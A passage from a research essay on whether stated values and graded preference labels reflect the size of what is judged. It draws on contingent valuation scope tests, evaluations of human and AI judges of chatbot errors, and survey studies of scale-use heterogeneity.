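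Other researchers have counted differently. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, reported that, of 22 studies from Carson's review, four failed the scope test and two had mixed results. They found even this troubling, and asked what would happen to the theory of gravity if one rock in five didn't fall. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in their review *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, classed only a little more than a third of studies as clear passes.

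These counts differ partly because they treat ambiguous studies differently. Carson listed a study if it contained a significant scope effect, even if some of its other comparisons failed, while Desvousges, Mathews and Train put such studies in a "mixed" category. Both approaches depend on what researchers choose to publish. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), the economist John Whitehead recalls submitting a paper that showed which statistical models produced a scope effect and which didn't. A referee called this "nonsense", the editor agreed, and the published version contained only one model, which did produce a scope effect. Another of his papers kept the full analysis, so it went into the mixed category. Whitehead defends the method, but his story suggests that the published pass rate is too high.

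*Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?* (Smith and Osborne, 1996) combined surveys about visibility in US national parks, which avoids relying on any one small sample. Carson reports from an earlier version that values varied systematically with the size of the improvement. This is reassuring, although the surveys also differed in other ways, and people can judge visibility with their own eyes.

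Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Replication of Split-Sample Hypothesis Tests*, used data from many surveys to examine the single yes/no question format. Economists favor this format because it can give people a reason to answer truthfully, but the resulting values can be imprecise and unreliable. A survey may therefore fail a scope test just because it has too few respondents, and a survey that passes may fail when it is repeated.

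The evidence is against the strongest version of the criticism, which is that people give roughly the same figure regardless of the amount being valued. It is much less informative about whether their figures grow as fast as the strength of their preferences.

### An oil spill in Lofoten

With enough respondents, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, therefore also looked at the size of the effect. In 2013 they surveyed 1,400 Norwegians online about oil spills in Lofoten, an Arctic archipelago. Respondents read that a shipping accident would certainly cause a spill within ten years unless the government took preventive measures. Depending on the respondent's group, the spill would be small, medium, large or very large, soiling from 5 to 400 kilometers of coast and killing different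 numbers of birds and seals. Each person then said whether they would pay a specified annual tax, between 100 and 2,500 Norwegian kroner, to prevent it.

Average household WTP was NOK 1,086 for the small spill, 1,418 for the medium one, 1,639 for the large one and 1,869 for the very large one (about $116 to $200). The difference between the smallest and the largest was clearly significant, but a test averaged over all six pairs of spills was not. A statistical method that made fewer assumptions about how values are distributed gave a much smaller increase of 16%, from NOK 1,141 for the small spill to 1,327 for the very large one. These results leave out a quarter of the respondents, mostly people who rejected the scenario or whose reasons for their answer had little to do with the spill. The scope effect was weaker when they were included.

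For the main estimates, the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills is 0.27. Lopes and Kipperberg judge an elasticity of about 0.2 to be adequate. But the formula is misleading for such a large increase. It divides the change in the amount by the average of the two amounts, so the percentage change can't exceed 200%. The 80-fold increase in soiled coast counts as 195%, and an 8,000-fold increase would count as barely more.

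Another measure is the constant elasticity that would produce the observed growth. This elasticity equals $\ln(\text{WTP}_1/\text{WTP}_0)/\ln(q_1/q_0)$. The table gives both measures, calculated from the published averages.

| Comparison | Growth in amount | Growth in stated value | Midpoint elasticity | Constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved, mall survey | 100-fold | 1.10-fold | 0.05 | 0.02 |
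| Wilderness protected | about 10-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Coast kept clean, Lofoten | 80-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.27 | 0.12 |

By the second measure, 10% more coastline raised WTP in the Lofoten answers by a little over 1%, a small but real increase.

### How much sensitivity is enough?

Economic theory doesn't settle how much stated values should grow with the size of what is valued. Dugstad and colleagues explain that standard assumptions about preferences imply an elasticity between 0 and 1, but it can be arbitrarily close to 0. A person could consistently care a great deal about the first 2,000 birds and hardly at all about the next 198,000. Any elasticity above zero, however small, is therefore compatible with that person being rational, although few people would describe their feelings about birds this way.

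Some researchers have proposed a minimum elasticity of 0.2, which Dugstad and colleagues call ad hoc. The Lofoten survey meets this minimum with the midpoint formula but not with the constant elasticity. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, simulated surveys to find a likely range. Under one assumption about how value grows, 95% of the elasticities were between 0.63 and 1.00, and under another, between 0.18 and 0.97. The assumed curve also strongly affects elasticities estimated from real data. Dugstad and colleagues found that many studies in which people choose between packages of features use a linear formula, which makes the elasticity exactly 1 whatever people answer. With more flexible formulas, their own study of renewable energy in Norway produced elasticities from 0.13 to 0.58.

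The NOAA panel (Arrow and colleagues) called a survey unreliable if its answers showed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope. In 1994 they clarified that they hadn't meant a test of statistical significance. They wrote that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate", and that deciding what is plausible is a matter of judgment.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train see the adding-up test as a firmer check. In their 2012 review, they found only three studies with enough information to judge whether the response to scope was large enough. They concluded that it was too small in all three, including a water pollution study by Chapman and colleagues that had passed the ordinary scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that their critics had misread the scenarios and that the criteria couldn't be applied to their study.

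By then the critics had run their own survey, modeled on the disputed one. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, asked separate groups to value either a whole package of water improvements or one of its four parts. The researchers described each part as an addition to the parts before it, as the theory requires. The four values did not add up to the value of the whole. The researchers concluded that either people hadn't answered truthfully or their preferences didn't follow standard theory.

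Whitehead disputes this result because the data are so noisy. Fewer people should agree to pay as the price rises, but in one version of the data the share who agreed to pay for the whole package went up and down like a roller coaster. For one of the parts, fewer than half would pay even the lowest price. By his estimate, the parts are worth $1,114 in total, while the whole is worth somewhere between $234 and $2,062. The sum falls inside that range, so he finds no proof of a contradiction. (An earlier version of his argument contained a statistical error, which he calls embarrassing.)

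Whitehead's criticism of the data is convincing, but it doesn't show that the method works. A range that wide would also fit a whole worth a quarter of the sum of its parts. The survey is too imprecise to show whether the answers add up. BP, which had a stake in the result, funded the survey after its 2010 oil spill. Whitehead had worked as a consultant for Florida, which was seeking damages for the same spill.

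In 2012 Hausman again listed insensitivity to scope among his main objections, although the OECD describes the review he based this on as selective. Carson argues that a well-designed survey usually passes the scope test. Both can be right, because a survey can pass even if the stated values reflect only a small part of a large difference.

### Judging options alone or side by side

In Kahneman and Knetsch's experiment, groups that each saw a different good stated similar amounts, which is separate evaluation. But people who divided one amount among several goods, which is close to joint evaluation, distinguished sharply between them. Christopher Hsee's *Less Is Better* (1998) showed how much the difference between separate and joint evaluation can matter, using goods whose sizes were clear.

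In one experiment, people said what they would pay for a set of dishes. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, seven intact and nine broken. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller one and $23 for the larger one, while people who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller one and $32 for the larger one. In another experiment, people who saw only one serving of ice cream offered more for seven ounces overflowing a small cup ($2.26) than for eight ounces in a large cup that wasn't full ($1.66). People who saw both servings offered more for the larger one.

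Hsee's explanation is that some features are easier to judge on their own than others. Anyone can see that a cup is overflowing or that a saucer is broken. But few people know whether eight ounces is a lot of ice cream or whether 31 intact dishes is a generous set, so these numbers have little influence without a comparison. A figure like 20,000 birds may have little influence for the same reason.

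Feelings can also make numbers matter less. In *Music, Pandas, and Muscles* (2004), Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people what they would donate to save either one panda or four. People offered considerably more for four than for one when dots represented the pandas, but about the same when cute pictures did. Hsee and Rottenstreich argue that people who respond with feeling notice whether there is a panda to save but pay little attention to how many, while people who calculate use the number.

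Joint evaluation doesn't always make a difference, though. Another research team asked each respondent about all four sizes of Lofoten spill, and Lopes and Kipperberg report that the values were almost identical to their own. The match is also odd because the other team asked about a single payment and Lopes and Kipperberg asked about a yearly one. A household that would pay NOK 1,869 once should offer much less per year. The question formats also differed, which may have hidden the effect of the number of payments, but people seem to have given that number little thought.

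Joint evaluation is not always more accurate, because a side-by-side comparison can draw attention to a difference that nobody would notice when using either product alone. In AI feedback, Likert ratings are separate evaluations and strength labels are joint ones, so these experiments suggest, but don't show, that strength labels would reflect size better.

### Why the values grow slowly

Lopes and Kipperberg found 13 explanations for insensitivity in the literature. Anyone measuring strength of preference needs to know whether the answers are accurate. Nearly flat answers are correct if extra birds matter less and less to people, but they understate large differences if people care about the extra birds and the survey doesn't register it.

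Economists usually explain flat answers by diminishing value, and sometimes this is clearly right. In a study of giant panda conservation that Lopes and Kipperberg cite, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest something similar for Lofoten, because Norwegians see it as exceptional and any serious spill might spoil it. The adding-up test can check this explanation. People who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 should offer only about $8 for the other 198,000 once the first 2,000 are safe. If they offer another $80, diminishing value can't explain the flat answers. Unfortunately, the main test of this kind produced poor data.

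Disbelief in the scenario is easier to check. The Lofoten respondents had read that the spill was certain, but when asked afterward they put the chance of a small spill at 54% on average and the chance of a very large one at 27%. Adjusting for this raised the gap in stated value between the smallest and largest spills from 1.7-fold to 2.3-fold. Disbelief can't explain most of the insensitivity, though, because multiplying each length of soiled coast by its believed probability still gives a 40-fold difference, from 2.7 to 108 kilometers. In a study of Kentucky horse farms, people valued saving all the farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all.

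A poorly designed survey can offer two groups what is effectively the same thing. If a program protects a habitat for two endangered species, respondents may reasonably assume that three other species living there will benefit too, so asking a second group about all five doesn't change the offer. A 2011 meta-analysis found that values respond more to scope when surveys describe the change as an absolute quantity rather than a percentage. Redesign can help. Carson describes a study of toxins in sport fish in which the pilot found no difference between a full and a partial information program, but a clearer version did. However, the reasoning can become circular. If researchers revise a survey until it passes and blame design whenever one fails, the pass rate is weak evidence of how people normally answer.

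Kahneman and Knetsch's explanation is moral satisfaction, which would make people pay about the same for any equally worthy cause. Carson objects that economists should not judge motives, and that a value is real if the person would actually pay. Whether people would pay is a separate problem. His argument is a fair defense of the total, but it doesn't show how much better a large program is than a small one. Some evidence suggests that moral motives depend on how people pay. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, published in *Psychological Science*, found that a model based on moral norms explained people's stated willingness to pay for environmental quality except when the payment was a tax. The Lofoten payment was a tax, yet the values still grew slowly, so moral satisfaction is probably not the whole explanation there. Controlling for moral satisfaction raised the midpoint elasticity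 from 0.27 to 0.38 but didn't make the differences between spills more significant.

The most radical explanation comes from Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), who argue in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* that dollar answers are better understood as expressions of an attitude than as statements of value. On this account, a person reads about birds drowning in oil, feels upset, and picks an amount that seems to match the feeling, much as they would pick a point on a rating scale. The number of birds hardly affects the feeling, so it hardly affects the amount. This also explains why dollar answers correlate highly with other measures of how much people like or dislike something, and why the amounts vary so much from person to person. People can share an attitude but have different ideas of what counts as a large amount of money.

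Attitudes can lead people to value a smaller good above a larger one. Heberlein and colleagues interviewed property owners in northern Wisconsin about goods that included lakes, wolves and biodiversity. They later reported that people valued biodiversity in their own two counties more than biodiversity in the wider region if they knew the local area better, liked it more and had more experience of it. The wider region included the two counties, so it is hard to see these answers as prices for two amounts of the same thing. Wolves are a different case, because a person might want 300 of them in the area but not 800. A lower value for 800 wolves would then fail a scope test even though it accurately described that person's preferences.

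No single explanation fits all the evidence. Disbelief and confusing surveys explain part of the problem, and diminishing value may explain much of the rest in some cases. But the attitude account fits both the dollar answers in the bird study and the panda experiment, where replacing dots with pictures removed the effect of number. If it is right even some of the time, a larger amount might reflect only a stronger feeling, and asking for money doesn't guarantee the ready-made unit that Whitfill and Slocum hoped for.

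## Do graded labels reflect how large an improvement in an AI response is?

Economists can vary the number of lakes or birds in a survey. For an AI response, the closest equivalents are the number of errors, how severe they are and how many people they affect. Raters can see the first two if they read carefully, but they often can't see how many people are affected. Someone who reads one answer about a painkiller doesn't know whether ten people or a million will ask the same question. If developers draw training prompts from real use, common questions appear more often and so have more influence on training. The label then only has to reflect the people affected by a single answer, such as everyone who drinks from a well that an engineer treats on a chatbot's advice.

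A strength label can stay the same even when an improvement is larger, for two reasons. The rater may not register the size. If a response fixes nine errors, for example, they may notice only one, or notice all nine but feel much as they would about one. Or the rater may know that one improvement is far larger than another but have no higher category to choose. More careful raters would help only with the first problem.

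### A hundredfold difference on a three-step scale

Adding up three-step labels can lead a developer to choose the worse model even when neither side of the trade-off is trivial, as one side was in the earlier medical example. Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 10 and 100, and raters correctly rank them as "slightly better", "better" and "much better", coded as 1, 2 and 3. One model makes a single improvement worth 100, and another makes four worth 10 each. The first model is better by 100 to 40, but its labels add up to only 3, against 8 for the second. With INF-ORM's coding of 1, 3 and 10, the totals are closer, but the second model still scores higher, by 12 to 10.

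Coding the labels as 1, 10 and 100 would fix this example, because the labels happen to follow the logarithm of the true value. But if an improvement worth 1,000 is also labeled "much better", no coding can distinguish it from one worth 100.

The top label can apply to improvements that aren't very large, which leaves no way to mark larger ones. In the guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their raters, the example of "much better" uses a prompt asking for a list of ways to increase oxygen emissions, with lower-case letters as item markers. The worse response used capitals and got some facts about respiration wrong. Likert ratings don't add much information here, because they agree closely with the preference labels and approach their limit in the same cases. In the same data, 93.4% of strong preferences came with a helpfulness gap of 3 or 4 points, and the largest possible gap is 4.

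In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful posts. Participants could name any amount of money as a fine for the poster, and any amount that Facebook should spend on removing the post immediately. The researchers chose open amounts because a five- or seven-point scale would have limited how fast severity could appear to rise. When they ordered the kinds of posts from least to most severe, the average amounts grew exponentially in every country.

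This supports the idea that short scales hide large differences, but the shape of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It depends on which posts were on the list, and one participant set an 18-digit fine, so the researchers had to cap the top 5% of answers. Open-ended scales may also produce such curves by themselves. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) reports that open-ended ratings of search results follow a log-normal distribution, with many small values and a few enormous ones. As a compromise, it tests a scale from 0 to 100, which allows finer distinctions than a short scale but again limits how high a rating can go.

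Shortening a scale can also change which AI model looks more dangerous. In *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), AI judges scored the errors of 21 language models from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time, but DeepSeek's errors were more often grave. Among the more serious errors, each extra point of severity cut the number of errors at least that bad by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. When Wang merged the nine steps into seven, the ranking of models by this rate of decline correlated only 0.43 with the original ranking, and with five steps the correlation fell to 0.16. Part of this is probably because the measure is fragile, as its relationship with model size changes direction when the cutoff for a serious error moves. The full scale also has a ceiling, since any confident fabrication scores 3.5 or 4, whatever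 harm it might do.

### Comparing responses together, grading them alone

A rater who labels strength of preference sees both responses, which makes it easier to tell which one is better. But the rater grades each comparison without the others in view, and training has to weigh comparisons against one another. For example, someone who corrects a drug dose in one response and a typo in another never has to say how much more the first correction matters. The direction of the preference therefore comes from joint evaluation, while its strength, when compared across prompts, comes from something closer to separate evaluation. Hsee's experiments suggest that the size of an improvement will then have little influence on the label if that size is hard to judge alone.

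This argument is plausible, but raters grade many comparisons and remember some of them. A lethal dose also looks serious even when there is no typo to compare it with.

People can also grade severity across separate items if they know the range. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students to rate image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one error about a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing color. Descriptions with the wrong gender scored an average of 31 points lower than those with the wrong clothing type. The students had first practiced on all four kinds of error, which raters of chatbot responses rarely do. The study varied the kind of error but not the number of errors, and nobody knows how large the gap should have been.

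### Planted and counted errors

The closest thing to a scope test with human judges is an experiment in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023). Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions correctly, then write versions with one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Judges compared two answers at a time and picked the better one or called a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a chess rating system that works much like the Bradley–Terry model.

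| Answer (about 100 words) | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

Every group put the answers in the right order, so they all pass a simple scope test. But the crowd workers' ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with three major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts, counting a tie as half a win. The crowd workers' ratings also imply that an answer with three minor errors would beat one with three major errors only 51% of the time. They rated a correct answer of half the length at 970, below the long answer with major errors.

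A short scale can't explain this, because the judges only had to pick a winner. The crowd workers seem to have missed the errors or not cared about them. The expert figures are rough because they rest on only 200 comparisons across 12 kinds of answer. Nobody gave a strength label, so the experiment doesn't show what "much better" would have meant to these judges. People may miss errors partly because of wording. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that how assertive a response sounds skews the number of factual errors people perceive.

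Error counts in machine translation evaluation depend heavily on who does the counting. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave English–Russian translations from a yearly competition to 13 professional translators with no time pressure. The translators found 4.66 errors per passage, against 0.65 in the competition's own evaluation, and eight times as many major errors. They spent about six minutes on each passage, while the competition's raters spent about half a minute. A third group, more strictly selected and given more time than the competition's raters, used the competition's method and found 3.34 errors per passage. Skill and time varied together, so the study can't separate their effects, but the scale clearly wasn't the main reason the competition's raters found so few errors.

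The overall scores changed much less than the counts. For the human reference translation, the penalty calculated from marked errors rose from 0.99 to 9.38, but the score out of 100 fell only from 89 to 84. These scores come from different people, and the professionals' figure averages separate scores for accuracy and fluency, so this is only weak evidence that overall scores are insensitive to errors. The study also offers some evidence about short scales. Competition raters could label an error only minor or major, while the professionals had five levels and put more than a quarter of errors at the middle one.

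In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), people marked each error in a translation as minor or major, then scored the translation from 0 to 100. The score had a correlation of −0.52 with the number of major errors and −0.20 with the number of minor ones. The weights that best matched the scores counted one major error as 4.8 minor ones. So people who have just marked the errors do use their number and severity when they score the translation. But most raters of chatbot responses don't mark errors first, and a correlation doesn't show whether the ninth error lowers the score as much as the first.

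Graded labels on a bounded scale can't reflect the size of every improvement. Replacing part of some translations with random words, as an attention check, lowered the average score from 79.5 to 52.6. If every such error lowered the score by the same 27 points, a third would bring it to about zero and a fourth would have no effect. A penalty based on the number of errors has no such limit, but it doubles when a text is twice as long and has twice as many errors. Whether that is right depends on how the text will be used. For example, six wrong doses in a long answer can harm six patients, however much correct text surrounds them.

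### Do AI judges register size?

Developers increasingly use language models to grade responses, but these judges can also fail to penalize errors. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Claude 3 Opus lowered its score for only 8 of 74 answers with planted number errors. That model is long out of date, but using a more capable judge doesn't fully solve the problem.

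Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors in medical answers and scored them with rubrics, which are checklists of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. In 80% of their reviews, clinicians who checked a sample said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubrics often gave the original and the altered answer the same score, and in one example a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference. If no item on the checklist covers the dose, even a judge that spots the error can't record it. A short scale has a similar problem at its ceiling, where it lacks a category for better answers, but a rubric's missing category can be anywhere.

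*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives more direct evidence on judgments of number, comparing AI judges' error counts with those of experts on reports with 1 to 12 errors. Most judges counted too many errors when the experts found fewer than six and too few when they found more. Random mistakes by the judges or the experts could produce some of this pattern. But when the researchers planted a known number of errors, the judges still undercounted missing findings whenever there was more than one.

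*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of judges that assess images and text, found that judges scoring a single answer sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score enough. This gap between noticing and penalizing errors was smaller when they compared two answers. The result favors comparisons for detecting errors, but it provides little evidence on whether preferences get stronger as the number of errors increases.

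### A scope test for strength labels

No published study appears to have varied the size of an improvement and measured how human strength labels respond. A fairly simple test would use a set of correct responses and three flawed versions of each, with one, three and nine errors of similar severity. Each rater would compare a correct response with one of its flawed versions, without seeing the other two, and give a strength label. If $L_1$ and $L_9$ are the average labels for one and nine errors, the constant elasticity is $\ln(L_9 / L_1) / \ln 9$. An average that rises from 1.6 to 2.4 gives 0.18. With labels coded 1, 2 and 3, the highest possible value is 0.5, which would require every rater to choose "slightly better" for one error and "much better" for nine. A low elasticity could therefore come from the raters or from the scale.

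To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask a second group of raters to score each improvement with any number they like, relative to a standard improvement that counts as 10. If these scores grow much faster than the labels as improvements get larger, the label scale is too short. If both the scores and the labels stay flat, the raters aren't registering size, and a third group could rate the same responses with the errors highlighted. If the third group's answers do grow with the size of the improvement, the earlier raters had missed errors. If they don't, the earlier raters probably saw the errors but gave little weight to how many there were.

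Ratings that stay about the same as the number of errors grows could still be correct, because a response with three errors may already be useless. An adding-up test could check this by having one more group compare the one-error and nine-error versions on an open-ended numerical scale.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models found it harder to reject wrong answers with natural errors than those with errors researchers had asked for. A test with planted errors could therefore make raters look more sensitive than they are in practice. Researchers could use the same design to vary the severity of an error, with a dose that is wrong by a tenth, tenfold or a hundredfold, or the number of people affected, with the same faulty water-treatment advice given to a household, a village or a city.

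## Does the same rating mean the same thing from different people?

Averaging strength labels from many raters makes sense only if the raters mean the same thing by them. Survey researchers also pool ratings from people who may use the same scale differently, a problem they call scale-use heterogeneity. Most of the research on this problem and how to correct for it comes from surveys about happiness, health and customer satisfaction.

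### Shift, stretch and other response styles

Suppose three guests have the same opinion of two hotels. The first, a typical rater, gives them 50 and 70 out of 100. The second rates everything 10 points higher (a shift) and gives 60 and 80. The third places ratings 1.5 times as far from 60 as the first does (a stretch) and gives 45 and 75.

A shift disappears when we subtract one rating from the other, so the second guest's gap is still 20 points. The third guest's gap is 30, which looks like a stronger preference. Stretch also gives people unequal influence on an average. If the third guest preferred one hotel by 30 points and a guest who halves every difference preferred the other by 10, the first hotel would have the higher average, even though the two preferences are equally strong.

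Survey researchers call such habits response styles. Extreme responding means favoring the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding means favoring the middle. Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with statements, or give high ratings, whatever the question is about. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) treats agreement bias and its opposite as shifts, extreme responding as a large stretch, and midpoint responding as a small one.

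Questionnaire designers often reverse half the statements, so that a happy person agrees with some and disagrees with others. This should cancel agreement bias, but only if people shift their answers equally on both kinds of statement. Benjamin and colleagues know of no test of that assumption. Reversing statements also doesn't correct for stretch.

Some people simplify a long scale by using only a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education predicts who does this, as does income to a lesser extent. He argues that the habit helps explain why more education appears to add little to life satisfaction, or even reduce it, once researchers account for income.

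### Estimating scale use from the answers themselves

The simplest remedy is to subtract each person's average rating from their answers and divide by the standard deviation of their ratings. This removes shift and stretch, but it also removes real differences between people. Someone who gives high ratings because their life is good ends up with the same average as someone who is miserable.

Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity* (2001), developed a more careful version for customer surveys. McCulloch and Rossi give its equations in the documentation for their software. Each customer $i$ has an unobserved, or latent, judgment $y_{ij}$ on question $j$:

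$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + \tau_i + \sigma_i z_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average judgment on that question, $\tau_i$ is the customer's personal location, $\sigma_i$ is their personal spread, and $z_{ij}$ is how far their opinion departs from the average. The customer then picks category $d$ if the judgment falls between the cutpoints $c_{d-1}$ and $c_d$. Everyone has the same cutpoints, which follow a curve:

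$$c_d = a + bd + ed^2$$

If $e$ is zero, the categories between the two ends are equally wide. If it is positive, they get wider toward the top.

For example, three customers might all think the service was one unit better than average but rate it differently. They answer on a five-point scale with cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the question has an average judgment of 3. The first customer, with a location of 0 and a spread of 1, has a latent judgment of 4 and answers 4. The second, with a location of 0.8 and the same spread, has a latent judgment of 4.8 and answers 5. The third, with a location of 0 and a spread of 0.4, has a latent judgment of 3.4 and answers 3.

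Each part of the model is estimated from a different pattern in the data. The average answer to each question determines $\mu_j$. A customer's location depends on how far their answers are above or below those averages across the questionnaire, and their spread depends on how much their answers vary around that level. Assuming that judgments follow a bell curve, how often people use each category determines $e$. As on a utility scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the model sets $a$ and $b$ by convention. It also makes 1 the most common spread and centers the locations on 0, because otherwise every location could rise and every question average fall by the same amount without changing the predicted answers.

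All this requires many answers per person, and McCulloch and Rossi warn against using the software on surveys with only a few questions. Even on a long questionnaire, a customer who gives 9s and 10s throughout may be generous or may have received excellent service. The model allows opinions on different questions to be correlated, so both explanations can fit those answers, and which one it favors depends heavily on its statistical assumptions. Benjamin and colleagues object that this whole family of methods confuses differences in scale use with differences in what people think.

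### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

Researchers can compare different scales directly if everyone judges the same cases. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each read ten cases in which an injured customer sued a company. Respondents were to assume that the company already had to pay $200,000 in compensation. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was and another rated how severely to punish it, while a third group set punitive damages in dollars. Details such as the company's size varied, making 28 versions of the cases in all.

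Demographic groups ranked the cases almost identically on punishment. The correlation between men's and women's average ratings was 0.97, and the correlations between income groups were about 0.99.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each version and taking the median as the verdict. They did this many times and measured how well one set of 28 verdicts matched another. They also compared the verdicts with the median dollar award in the whole sample, which they used as an estimate of what the community would award.

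| Question | Match between sets of 12-person juries | Match between sets of 30-person juries | Match between 12-person juries and the community's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

In one case against a large company, the typical jury awarded $2 million, but the middle 95% of awards ranged from $500,000 to $15 million. Dollar awards varied so much that juries' punishment ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 predicted the community's dollar awards better than juries' own dollar awards did.

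Sunstein and colleagues explain this with a distinction from laboratory studies of perception. A category scale has two ends, each with a verbal description, while a magnitude scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. When people judge the brightness of lights on a magnitude scale, the experimenter can tell them to call one light 10, a reference number known as a modulus. Without it, one person may call three lights 1, 2 and 4, while another calls them 50, 100 and 200. Both judge each light to be twice as bright as the one before, but their numbers have nothing else in common.

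Jurors naming dollar amounts don't have a modulus either. Two jurors may agree that one company deserves twice the punishment of another, but one may award $100,000 and $200,000 while the other awards $5 million and $10 million. The verdict then depends on which of them is on the jury. Taking logarithms turns this difference into a constant shift, and Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable, but they reply that companies have to pay in dollars. The correlation of 0.42 probably also reflects a few enormous awards, so jurors may agree more about the relative seriousness of the cases than it suggests.

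The scales from 0 to 6 have the same ceiling problem as short scales for AI responses. Jurors who saw a case on its own also tended to place it near the middle, although this had much less effect than the use of dollars. One remedy Sunstein and colleagues suggest is to have jurors rank a new case among a preset list of cases, and then convert the rank into dollars with a formula based on the whole population's answers. The list would serve the same purpose as the standard oil spill that Arrow and colleagues proposed.

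The study also shows why identical rankings don't rule out a shift. Women ranked the cases as men did but rated the behavior about half a point more outrageous on average. They may have been more outraged, or they may have given higher numbers for the same outrage. Their dollar awards were also higher, which is consistent with both explanations.

Unlike real juries, the simulated ones didn't deliberate before deciding. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson reviews later experiments by some of the same researchers and reports that deliberation made awards larger and more variable. Exxon, which faced a huge punitive award over the Exxon Valdez spill, paid for the 1997 study.

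### Can ratings even show which group is happier?

Suppose a survey asks two groups whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. In group A, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, and in group B they are 20%, 55% and 25%. If the answers count as 0, 1 and 2, in that order, group A is happier on average, at 1.10 against 1.05. But if "very happy" counts as 1.5, group B is happier, at 0.925 against 0.90. We can't tell from the answers which coding is right.

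In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem affects nearly all research on happiness. Even if group A has more very happy people and fewer unhappy ones than group B, we can't be sure that group A is happier overall, because people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are, and the survey doesn't show how happiness is distributed within each category.

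Researchers usually fill this gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, then estimating the curve's average and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this assumption settles which group is happier only if the spreads are exactly equal. If happiness $H$ follows a bell curve with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then the average of $e^{H}$ is

$$e^{\,m + s^2/2}$$

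Suppose $H$ has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in group B. Group A has the higher average $H$, but group B has the higher average $e^{H}$ (2.77 to 2.72), because $e^{H}$ gives more weight to very high values and group B has more of them. Both versions put every individual in the same order, so the survey answers fit both equally well. If the group with the higher average also had the larger spread, $-e^{-H}$, or a more sharply curved version of it, would reverse the result.

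Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of research using transformations they consider plausible. Their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, lists these areas, which include comparisons between countries and the effects of marriage, children and disability. Bond and Lang also tested the hypothesis that different groups turn happiness into answers by the same rule, and consistently rejected it.

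One reply from other economists is to compare medians, since relabeling the scale can't change which group's median is higher. This ranks the groups but doesn't measure how much happier one is. Another is to use response times. People tend to answer faster when their feeling is far from the border between two categories, so response times contain information about differences within a category.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) discusses these replies and builds on an earlier result by Kaiser and Vendrik on when relabeling can reverse a regression estimate. If unemployment makes people less likely to be above each cutoff on the scale, no relabeling can make unemployment look good for happiness. A reversal is possible only if the effect has different signs at different cutoffs, as in the example of groups A and B.

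### How unequal are the steps?

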